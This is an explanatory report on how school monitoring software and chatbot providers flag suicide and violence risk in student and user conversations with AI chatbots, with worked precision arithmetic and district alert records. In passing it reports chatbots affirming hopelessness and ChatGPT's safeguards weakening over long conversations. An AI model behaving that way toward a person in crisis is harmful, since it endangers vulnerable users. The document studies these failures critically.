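# What School Monitoring Software Shows About Third-Party Monitoring of AI Conversations

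## How school monitoring works and who now reads chatbot conversations

School monitoring software scans what students write, search for and browse, and reports worrying content to adults under the student's name. American middle and high schools adopted it widely over the past decade, mostly in the hope of preventing suicide, violence and bullying. Web filtering, which federal law mandates, only blocks pages such as those about self-harm, whereas monitoring software also shows a school official which student tried to open them.

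The companies that sell monitoring software are large, though few people outside schools know their names. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) reports that Gaggle, one of the most widely used, serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts. Gaggle (2021) said in a letter to three US senators that it had been monitoring students for 12 years. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that such companies together monitor most American schoolchildren, and Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now* repeated this, but no up-to-date public data are available to check it.

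The same companies now scan students' conversations with AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer typed messages in ordinary language. Chatbot companies and apps that parents install scan them too. All of these use *third-party monitors*, which are classifiers or people outside the exchange between user and chatbot who read the conversation and can act on it. A *classifier* is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "suicide risk" or "no concern". There is still little evidence on how well monitors of chatbot conversations work or what harms they cause the people they watch, but monitoring in schools has a much longer record.

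### One sentence through the school pipeline

Suppose a student at home types "I don't want to be here anymore" into a Google document on a school laptop at 9 p.m.

The vendor needs access to the document, which it can get through the student's school account, a browser extension, software on the laptop, or a direct link between its own systems and Google's or Microsoft's. The route determines what the vendor can see. Account access works on any computer where the student signs in, while laptop software covers only that laptop but can include programs other than the browser. Gaggle offers both. It monitors district Google and Microsoft accounts around the clock, at school or at home, and has added an agent for district Windows machines. US privacy law permits this access by letting schools share identifiable student information with contractors who do school work for them.

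Next, in an automated scan, a classifier scores the sentence or checks it against a rule. If the result passes a set *threshold*, the software marks the text with a *flag*. No person has looked at anything yet. The example is hard to interpret because the student may be suicidal, hate the new school, or be writing a short story.

Some vendors then have a person review each case. According to the product page for Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Alert*, reviewers rate cases as low, medium, high or imminent. The signs of an imminent threat are access to a weapon, a plan, specific details, and goodbye letters or similar content. The sentence about not wanting to be here has none of these by itself, so a reviewer would have to look at its context.

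An *alert* is a notice to someone who can intervene, such as a school official, a parent or the police. Lightspeed automatically emails school staff without waiting for the reviewer, unless the school has chosen to hold such emails. The reviewer adds a summary email for high-risk cases and a phone call for imminent ones. Gaggle says its staff review every concern and notify the district once they have confirmed an incident. Reviewing first lets staff stop a false alarm before it reaches the school, whereas a reviewer who works alongside the automatic email can mostly only add urgency to an alarm the school already has.

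*Escalation* means passing a case to someone with more power to act. Lightspeed's staff call the people on the school's contact list in order. If nobody answers and the threat looks imminent, they call the local police, which is a plausible outcome at nine in the evening. The alert includes context such as recent searches and browsing history, and it goes to school officials, not to parents.

The school's response to an alert is the least documented part of the process. A counsellor might talk to the student the next morning, or an administrator might phone home or close the case. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* lists how teachers and administrators respond to alerts among the questions that still need research.

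Four numbers describe how well such a pipeline performs. The *base rate* is the share of people or conversations in which the danger is present. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases the monitor catches. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. *Precision*, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags or alerts that are real cases. A counsellor with forty alerts to open cares most about precision, while the parents of a student who meant what they wrote care about sensitivity. Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. When the danger is rare, precision can be poor even if the classifier seldom errs.

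None of the four covers the *chilling effect*, in which people say, search or ask less because they believe someone is watching. A student who knows about the software may never type the sentence. The vendor would then record one fewer alert, and nobody could tell whether the student was feeling better or had only stopped writing it down.

### What fourteen companies offer

The best overview of the industry is *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), by O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, from the University of California San Diego. They searched a database of government purchasing records and an index of educational technology, and cross-checked the results against news coverage and interviews. They started with 169 candidate companies and excluded most because they did not claim to monitor students' communications, social media or browsing. They also excluded four that did not tie alerts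 to individual students and three that had closed, which left 14. Two coders then independently checked each company's website against a list of 40 features and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| What the company's website reports | Companies (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock, anywhere outside school | 12 |
| AI to flag student activity | 10 |
| After-hours alerts to school administrators | 10 |
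| A human team that reviews automated alerts | 6 |
| At least some monitoring of personal accounts | 6 |
| At least some monitoring of student-owned phones | 5 |
| "Wellness" or "risk" scores for individual students | 4 |
| Crisis response by the company's own staff, including calls to police | 2 |

Twelve of the 14 companies monitor students at all hours, but only six said that a person checks what the software flags. Four companies automate their flagging but did not explain how. Just one company published its prices.

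O'Daffer and colleagues also point out that students whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored more than students who have their own laptop. Students who rely on a school computer are often poorer.

The census counts what companies put on their websites between February and June 2024, and websites are marketing, a weakness the paper acknowledges. Some of the counts also look too low now. The census lists Gaggle among the companies without a review team, while Gaggle says that trained staff review every safety concern. The two companies in the last row are Gaggle and Netsweeper, yet Lightspeed Systems also says it will call the police when school contacts don't answer. The companies may have changed their services or only their web pages. Either way, the figures of six and two better describe what vendors advertised in early 2024 than the industry today.

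### The move into chatbot conversations

Extending monitoring to chatbots took little new technology, because a vendor that already sees what a student types in a browser can also see what the student types to ChatGPT. Gaggle launched its browser monitoring in early 2024, and it covers conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. In one incident the company describes, a student typed a message to a chatbot about a breakup, depression, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Gaggle issued an alert even though the student never sent the message.

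GoGuardian (2025) extended its Beacon product to AI chat sites in the summer of 2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the companion app Talkie. That autumn, Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) described vendors that warned schools of deadly risks from chatbots while selling products to address those risks. The vendors' commercial interest is a reason to look closely at their numbers, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

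Later products let adults read a student's whole chatbot conversation, whereas alert systems show them only the few passages that a classifier flags. Lightspeed Systems' *Governing AI in Schools* introduces a feature that captures entire student conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. In August 2026, GoGuardian (2026) gave administrators a similar view of students' conversation history. The stated purposes were academic integrity, privacy and AI policy, and did not include suicide prevention.

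Demand for monitoring is likely to grow. Until August 2026, Google Classroom offered the Gemini chatbot only to students aged 18 and over. Google then opened it to students of all ages, and schools had little time to decide how to restrict or monitor it (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*).

Lightspeed Systems' *AI Is Here. But Is AI Safe for Students?* reports that monitoring found more than 10,000 incidents across over 130 AI-related domains in a year, even though about 85% of schools block most generative AI for most students. The company also gave Bloomberg a breakdown by service, which Gizmodo reprinted. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, accounted for 45.9% of the problematic conversations, ChatGPT for 37%, and all other services for 17.2%.

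These figures come from a vendor and aren't adjusted for how much students use each service, so they can't show that Character.AI is the most dangerous. A service with half the traffic would produce about half the flags even if it were equally risky. Popularity may explain part of the result. Linewize's *How Students Are Really Using AI Tools*, which draws on another vendor's data covering 2.3 million US students, found that character-based platforms overtook ChatGPT in school use in 2024. Blocking also distorts the comparison, because a school that blocks one service and overlooks another will see flags only from the second.

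Securly, another of the 14 companies, published *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), which gives both the number of chats and the number of flagged prompts for each service from December 2025 to April 2026. The last column below is the ratio of the two.

| Service | Chats | Flagged prompts | Flags per 100 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 838,344 | 35,934 | 4.3 |
| Gemini | 872,054 | 10,227 | 1.2 |
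| Securly AI Chat | 436,975 | 848 | 0.2 |
| Other educational tools | 105,103 | 420 | 0.4 |

Adjusting for use makes a large difference. Gemini had slightly more chats than ChatGPT but produced less than a third as many flags. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026), an earlier version of the data, shows the same ordering. These rates are rough because one chat can contain several flagged prompts, and because only districts that use a second Securly product, Aware, produce flags, so the two columns don't cover quite the same students. A flag also doesn't confirm a danger. Even if the difference is real, it could have more than one cause. Students may discuss their troubles with ChatGPT and use the chatbot with the school vendor's name on it for homework, which would itself be a small chilling effect. Character.AI has no row in the table, so the Securly data don't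 establish what Lightspeed's percentages mean.

Klein (2026) reported in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* that Securly flagged about 2% of AI interactions as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of students' internet searches. Students may tell chatbots things they would not type into a search box. Securly's chief executive, Tammy Wincup, offered another possible explanation, which is that the company has spent years tuning its system for searches, while its work on AI conversations is brand new. Part of the fivefold difference could therefore come from a higher rate of false positives in AI conversations.

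### Four arrangements for reading a chatbot conversation

The school vendor is only one of the parties that might read chatbot conversations, and who runs the monitor affects what it can access and who can be alerted.

The company that provides the chatbot is in the best position to see everything, because it has the full conversation on every device, and it can also change how the chatbot answers. For example, the mental health chatbot Ash, examined in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of 20,000 real conversations, is paired with a separate classifier for suicide and self-injury risk. A fast first stage flags anything possibly relevant, a slower and stricter second stage checks the flag, and a confirmed risk brings up a banner with crisis resources. Google sends Gemini users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a possible crisis, according to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards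 in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. OpenAI goes further for some users. After automated detection and human review, it may notify the parent of a linked teenager or, under a scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a person whom an adult user has chosen in advance. The obvious worry is that the company is checking its own product.

A school monitoring vendor has no stake in ChatGPT's reputation. It sees only what passes through school accounts and devices, or through any personal ones its software reaches. It reports to school officials, who can also discipline students.

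Parents can also install monitoring software. Bark (2025) began monitoring ChatGPT text conversations in February 2025, on Android phones and on a phone that the company sells. The Bark app alerts parents when it detects a potential problem, rather than giving them everything on the child's phone. This discloses less than the full transcripts that some schools can now open, but it relies on the parent being a safe person to tell.

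The fourth and least developed arrangement is an independent safety service, an outside organisation that works for neither a school nor a parent. The startup ThroughLine comes closest in practice. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired it to redirect users, and ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises verified helplines in 178 countries. But this service mainly gives companies a place to send people, which is a separate job from detecting who needs to go there. In research, *Development and Validation of the Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application (ASTRA)* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes an external system that reads whole mental health conversations between people and AI tools, and reports testing it on conversations that clinicians wrote for the purpose.

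An *independent monitor* is a third-party monitor that the chatbot's provider does not run. School vendors, parents' apps and outside services normally qualify. The classifier beside Ash does not, even if it is technically separate from the chatbot, because the same company operates both. School vendors can also lose their independence by providing the chatbot too. Securly monitors conversations with Securly AI Chat, and Gaggle has launched a student chatbot, ReachOut AI, backed by its own crisis counsellors. A vendor that sells both the chatbot and the monitor has much the same conflict of interest as OpenAI.

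### How a chatbot conversation differs from a school email

Lessons from monitoring school documents and searches apply only partly to chatbots, and one reason is the length of chatbot conversations. An email is usually short enough to judge on its own, but a chatbot conversation can run to hundreds of messages over several months, and the danger may lie in how it changes over that time. A monitor that checks each message separately can miss this change, while tracking the whole history requires storing and processing a great deal of harmless private talk. The chatbot's own safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline early on and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

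People also confide more in chatbots. A Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers, covered by Education Week (2025), found that they use AI companions partly to discuss problems they wouldn't take to someone close to them. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who died after confiding only in the chatbot. By OpenAI's figures, 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people if the service has 900 million users. This strengthens the arguments both for and against monitoring. A monitor might learn of a danger that no friend, parent or teacher would have heard about, but exposure would also do more harm to a user who chose the chatbot because no person was listening. In one case in Klein, a student asked a chatbot for help writing an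 email to their mother about having suicidal thoughts, and Securly revealed the student's identity to the district. Most people would want an adult to know, but the student was already trying to tell their mother.

A school owns the email accounts it gives students and can at least tell them so. But many chatbot conversations take place on a personal phone under a private login, where a school vendor may have no access. With adults, it is also harder to decide whom to alert, because there is no school or parent who is the obvious recipient. OpenAI's approach for adults depends on the user having named a contact beforehand.

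The last difference, which may matter most, is that a chatbot replies. A Google document does nothing when a student writes a suicide note in it, so any help has to come from whoever reads the alert. A chatbot can urge the person to call a hotline or a friend, but it can also agree that things are hopeless. Chatbots are getting better at recognising suicide risk, according to research covered by Axios in *Study* (2026). An outside monitor therefore has to watch both the user and the chatbot. Its benefit is whatever it adds to the chatbot's reply, which may already have been good, whereas in schools the alternative was usually that nobody noticed. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* also notes that users sometimes would rather keep talking to the chatbot than be handed to a human.

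## The arithmetic of looking for rare dangers

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares searching for unsafe conversations to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. A share *p* of the people monitored are in danger, and the monitor flags a share *s* of those, so true flags come to *sp* of the whole population. The other 1 − *p* are in no danger, and the monitor wrongly flags a share *f* of them, which adds *f*(1 − *p*). Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision:

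precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In a school district with 10,000 students, 50 of them at acute risk of suicide, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would catch 45 of the 50. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,950, or about 100 students. So 45 of roughly 145 flags would be correct, a precision of 31%. The list would still be useful if somebody had time to go through it carefully, because a student on it would be about 60 times as likely to be at acute risk as a student picked at random.

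Suppose a chatbot company with 100 million weekly users runs the same monitor. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in October 2025, 150,000 would be in danger. Suppose also that one in a million is planning violence, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | School: acute suicide risk | Chatbot: suicidal planning | Chatbot: planned violence |
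|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million |
| Base rate | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.0001% |
| People in danger | 50 | 150,000 | 100 |
| True flags | 45 | 135,000 | 90 |
| False flags | about 100 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Precision | 31% | 12% | 0.009% |
| False positive rate at which half the flags are real | 0.45% | 0.14% | 0.00009% |

Precision, the share of flags that are real, depends only on the base rate and the two error rates. Monitoring more users increases the number of people wrongly flagged but doesn't change precision. About one in eight flags for suicidal planning is real, compared with about one in 11,000 for violence.

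The last row sets the number of true flags equal to the number of false ones, which gives *f* = *sp*/(1 − *p*). When the danger is rare, this is slightly less than the base rate. If one user in a million is dangerous, a monitor whose flags are right half the time must wrongly flag fewer than one harmless user in a million.

OpenAI's actual practice is clearly stricter than the violence example. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that number. Two hundred referrals in three months is tiny compared with a million false flags in a week, so OpenAI must either flag far fewer people or discard nearly all the flags before they reach the police. Without a baseline, nobody outside the company can work out how many of the 200 referrals involved real threats or how many real threats OpenAI missed.

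The 0.15% is uncertain too, because a detector with a false positive rate of only 0.1% would flag 0.1% of users as suicidal even if none were. OpenAI warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly. A program that never flagged anyone in the school district would be 99.5% accurate. A monitor with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would be 95% accurate, but it would produce about 48 true flags and nearly 500 false ones, a precision of 9%. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) reports an accuracy above 95% for Bark's severe self-harm alerts but gives neither a base rate nor a false positive rate, so a school can't tell from the accuracy figure how many alerts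 will be real.

Precision depends as much on how the district defines the danger as on the software. Sumner and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 18.8% of US high school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide. If the district counted all of those students as real cases, and the monitor kept its 90% sensitivity and 1% false positive rate, precision would rise from 31% to 95% without any improvement in the monitor. The district would then have about 1,700 students to follow up.

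Test results can mislead in a similar way. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter caught 99.0% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages, so 99% of its flags were correct. Crises make up a smaller share of messages on real services, and the researchers calculated that the share of correct flags would fall to 72% if 2% of messages were crises, and to 38% if 0.5% were.

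Even these projections may be too optimistic, because the harmless half of the test consisted of messages about topics like appointments, insurance and diet, which are much easier to tell from a crisis than song lyrics or a dark joke. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, the filter's false positive rate rose to 14%, and its projected precision at a 0.5% base rate fell to 3.4%.

Results from real conversations are more encouraging, at least for a chatbot built for mental health. In *Beyond Simulations*, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash and found suicidal or self-injury content in six. An AI judge had flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55%. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The base rate of 1% is also high, as expected among people who sought out a mental health service. With the same error rates and OpenAI's base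 rate of 0.15%, the judge's precision would be about 15%.

### Counting chats instead of people

The worked examples count people, but a classifier usually scores one message or one conversation at a time, and each is another chance for a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chats. Someone who has 30 chats then has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of at least one false flag. A student who has 30 chats a week over a 36-week school year has a 66% chance.

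A vendor could therefore correctly quote a false positive rate of 0.1% per message while the rate per person is many times higher. If the chatbot monitor wrongly flagged 3% of harmless users a week instead of 1%, its precision for suicidal planning would drop from 12% to about 4%. Base rates also tend to be lower per message than per person. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent in only 0.05% of messages. At that base rate, the Verily filter would have a precision of about 6%, even if its error rates stayed as low as in its own test.

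This calculation treats chats as independent, which isn't quite right. A student writing a horror novel may set off the monitor every week, while a classmate who only asks about algebra never does. So false flags fall on fewer people than the formula predicts, and each of those people gets more of them. Repetition helps the monitor catch real cases. If someone in danger reveals it in three separate chats, and the monitor has an even chance of flagging each one, it will flag at least one of them seven times out of eight.

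### Adding a human reader

Human reviewers see a much higher base rate of real cases than the classifier did, because the classifier has already removed most of the harmless ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases they read and uphold 10% of the false ones. In the school district, they would read about 145 cases and pass on about 50, of which roughly 40 would be real, raising precision from 31% to 80%. But they would also dismiss four or five real cases, on top of the five the classifier missed, so the system would catch 81% of students at risk instead of 90%.

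For suicidal planning on the chatbot, the same reviewers would raise precision from 12% to 55%, but they would have to read more than 1.1 million cases a week. At five minutes per case, that is full-time work for about 2,400 people. The subtitle of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages.

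Human review helps much less with planned violence. Reviewers would read a million cases and uphold 81 real ones and 100,000 false ones, leaving precision below 0.1%. For half of the upheld cases to be real, reviewers could uphold only about one in 12,000 false cases. The classifier therefore has to be far stricter before cases reach reviewers, and it will then miss more of the hundred people who are planning violence.

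The rule for sending cases to human reviewers strongly affects how much they must read. The Ash researchers had an AI judge assess each of 10,000 sessions from September 2025 four times. Clinicians then read the 276 sessions that the judge had flagged at least once and the app's own classifier had missed, and they confirmed 45. For 10,000 sessions from December, the researchers required three flags out of four. Clinicians read 68 sessions and confirmed 35, so their reading fell by three quarters while the share they confirmed rose from 16% to 51%. The two batches contained different conversations, so the drop from 45 to 35 doesn't show how many cases the stricter rule missed.

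### Detecting a statement and predicting an act

Detecting statements of distress is a fairly modest task for a classifier, and a clinician can read the same words and judge whether it got them right. Predicting whether the writer will attempt suicide is a different task, and nobody can check the prediction until later. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is the share of users whose conversations contain certain signs, and most of them will not die by suicide.

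Suicide risk is hard to detect when people speak indirectly. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, though not about how or when. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical query and offered no crisis resources. Hanson also knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicide outside clinical settings.

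Doctors have tried to predict suicide for decades, with far more information about each patient than most monitors have. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but when most of them predicted that someone would die by suicide, they were right 1% of the time or less.

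Newer machine-learning tools have changed this only slightly. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies containing 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged only about 45% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. A tool's likelihood ratio, *s*/*f*, measures how many times more likely it is to flag a real case than a harmless one. The monitor in the school example has a ratio of 90, while the pooled ratios for the prediction algorithms were between 6.5 and 9.9.

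Spittal and colleagues then calculated what different ratios would mean for groups with different base rates:

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Precision at a ratio of 10 | Precision at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

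Chatbot users are much closer to the general population than to recent hospital patients. Even a tool five times as informative as current ones would be wrong about 99.5% of the people it flagged in the general population. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

A monitor that reported everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts, instead of trying to predict suicide, could still be a poor guide to who will die by suicide, even if it detected those statements perfectly. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such statements work as a warning, using 71 studies of 4.7 million people. Only 41% of those who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them earlier, and outside psychiatric settings the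 figure was 22%. Among people who had expressed such thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years, and 0.3% did in the non-psychiatric groups.

The results varied widely between studies and may not carry over to chatbots. An assessment years before a death is weaker evidence of risk than a conversation the night before, and some people tell a chatbot what they would never tell a doctor. Suicide plans were more strongly associated with later suicide than suicidal thoughts in general, although only four studies measured plans. This gives some support to vendors who treat a specific plan as more urgent than a vague wish to die. The other flags can still be useful even if few of the people flagged die by suicide, because someone who is thinking about suicide may need help whether or not they would ever act on it.

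### Setting the threshold by its costs

Many false flags may be acceptable if each one does little harm. If the response is a hotline number on the screen, a million people a week see a banner they didn't need, and most scroll past it. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to a stronger response in *Introducing parental controls*, which concedes that the system will sometimes raise a false alarm but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

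Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that whether a tool's precision is too low depends on what the flag leads to. They cite an economic study of US primary care, which found that safety planning and follow-up phone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide, or 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%.

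Some existing tools already exceed those levels. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of the mental health patients with the highest 5% of risk scores attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. These patients were seeing specialists, so the comparison with primary care is loose. The result still shows that a tool can be worth using when about 19 in 20 of the people it flags do not attempt suicide in that period.

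The same threshold missed more than half of the attempts and deaths. Spittal and colleagues object mainly to this, and would offer an assessment and effective aftercare to everyone treated in hospital for self-harm, whatever their score. Evidence may eventually narrow the disagreement. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had developed 167 models but tested only 14 on new patients. Five of those performed well. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

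The best threshold for responding depends on *B*, the good a response does in a real case, and *C*, the harm it does in a false one. If *q* is the probability that a case is real, responding is worthwhile when *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the good is 99 times the harm, responding is worthwhile when the probability is above 1%. If the good is only four times the harm, the probability must be above 20%.

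*B* includes only what the response itself achieves. A banner does almost no harm but may also do little good, so a mild response doesn't automatically justify a low threshold. A police visit might save a life or needlessly frighten a family. One monitor can reasonably use a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for the police.

The school district example illustrates the tradeoff. Its error rates are invented, but they move in the usual direction as the threshold changes.

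| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Cases caught | Cases missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% |
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 49 | 1 | 498 | 9% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 15 more students and adds 90 false flags, or six for each extra student. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches four more students and adds about 400 false flags, or about 100 for each, so it makes sense only if missing a student is worse than 100 false flags. A counsellor who thinks missing a student is as bad as 20 needless conversations should choose the middle threshold. If every flag sent police to a student's home, and the district thought a missed case was only three times as bad as a needless visit, the strict threshold would be better.

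A school that chose a filter on precision alone could end up with one that misses more than half of crises. Nelson and colleagues also ran OpenAI's general moderation model, which screens text for many kinds of harmful content, on their simulated messages. It raised one false flag, while the Verily filter raised seven. At a base rate of 0.5%, the moderation model's projected precision was 68%, compared with 38% for the Verily filter. But the moderation model missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages, while the Verily filter missed nine.

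False flags can also do more harm as they accumulate. The first of the week takes a few minutes of a counsellor's time. By the fiftieth, the counsellor may have started to skim, and may then miss a real alert. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this "alarm fatigue" can be a problem. Because of it, a school that sets its threshold to catch more students can end up catching fewer, unless it also has enough people to read the alerts.

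## What records of real alerts show

The school examples so far used made-up error rates because real ones are hard to find. Lurye (2025) notes in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that vendors keep figures such as the rate of false alerts private, so the public can learn them only where a school has kept its own count. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and campaigners who requested district data under public records laws.

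### How many alerts were false alarms

Lawrence, Kansas, has the most useful data, because school officials there judged the alerts they received. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. The Associated Press, for which Lurye reports, obtained the data through a records request and found that officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of the alerts as non-issues, including over 200 from homework. By the officials' judgement, precision was a little over one third. That is low given that Gaggle says its staff check every concern before notifying the district, and that an alert could count as real for bullying, drugs or nudity as well as for suicide.

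One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". In another case, administrators called students from a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity. Gaggle had already deleted the photos from the students' school accounts. Even the administrators couldn't see what the software had flagged, according to a report quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Students who had kept backups showed that the alert was false, and the district later adjusted its settings.

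Few of the alerts were urgent. Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* gives definitions of the alert categories, obtained from the district. "Questionable content" includes cyberbullying and mentions of suicide with no evidence of an imminent threat. A "possible student situation" is an imminent threat to the student or somebody else, and Gaggle contacts an administrator immediately. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* reports that in July 2024, about eight months after the launch, the superintendent said that Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items, that the district had acted on 1,000 of them, and that 28 were possible student situations. If officials went on to dismiss most of the alerts, "acted on" can't mean much more than "looked at".

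Gaggle still made far fewer false detections than the keyword-matching content filter it was replacing. The district ran both at first, and Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* gives the counts for the first few weeks, in November and December 2023. The old filter made 546,572 detections. Gaggle made 408, and 188 of those became alerts, nine of them urgent. A district spokesperson said most of the old filter's detections were false because it couldn't take context into account.

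The comparison makes Gaggle look somewhat better than it should, because it sets a raw keyword count against what was left after sorting by Gaggle's classifier and reviewers. The fairer match for the old system's half a million may be Gaggle's 260,000 flagged items, although those accumulated over eight months. A shorter list also doesn't prove that Gaggle kept the right cases. But nobody can read 20,000 detections a day, so in practice the old system hardly monitored anyone.

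Even 188 alerts were too many for the staff. The district had left its mental health teams out of the training, so some began receiving notifications at all hours without knowing what they were. Kansas law also requires a parent's consent before a school evaluates a student's mental health, so a team with an alert about suicidal thoughts could do little until it had reached the family. The superintendent apologised to the staff and said in the same meeting that the district believed some alerts had saved students' lives.

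Other districts have released counts, but not verdicts like Lawrence's. Herold (2019) gathered records and interviews from two Gaggle customers for *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*. The Seattle Times and the Associated Press later investigated Vancouver, Washington, and Owasso, Oklahoma, in a joint story that The Hechinger Report also published.

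| District | Period | Count | Who judged the alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | Over 1,200 alerts, almost two-thirds of them non-issues | School officials | Lurye |
| Grand Rapids, Michigan | August 2018 to February 2019 | Nearly 3,000 incidents, over 2,500 of them minor | Nobody (sorted by type only) | Herold |
| Evergreen, Washington | September 2018 to mid-March 2019 | Over 9,000 incidents, 84% of them minor | Nobody (sorted by type only) | Herold |
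| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students, some 10% of enrolment | Reporters, who gave no tally | The Hechinger Report |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, 281 of them for suicide | Nobody (sorted by type only) | The Hechinger Report |

In the two older cases, "minor" mostly means profanity. A minor incident isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the student did swear, but it has nothing to do with the dangers that persuade districts to buy the software. Evergreen eventually switched off the filters for profanity and hate speech. Its safety director said that a handful of incidents had let staff prevent fights or help students who were thinking of hurting themselves, but none had stopped a school attack.

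In Vancouver, Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and nearly 800 for threats of violence. The reporters found that many alerts were serious and many others were false alarms, such as one for an essay about the importance of consent. At the district's arts school, about one student in four had set off an alert, compared with one in ten across the district, as one would expect if the software misreads fiction. One sophomore there had to explain to the principal a short story with a mildly violent scene.

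A Vancouver counsellor gave a more favourable account. The counsellor receives three or four alerts a month, well below the number at which staff start to skim them. In about half of the cases, the district contacts parents immediately, and often the family had no idea that anything was wrong. The district pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, roughly what one extra counsellor would cost.

### How Vancouver exposed its students

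The reporters asked the Vancouver district what type of content set off alerts. Officials replied with links to screenshots that Gaggle had saved, not realising that the links needed no password. This gave the reporters almost 3,500 documents showing what students had written, with the students' names still on them.

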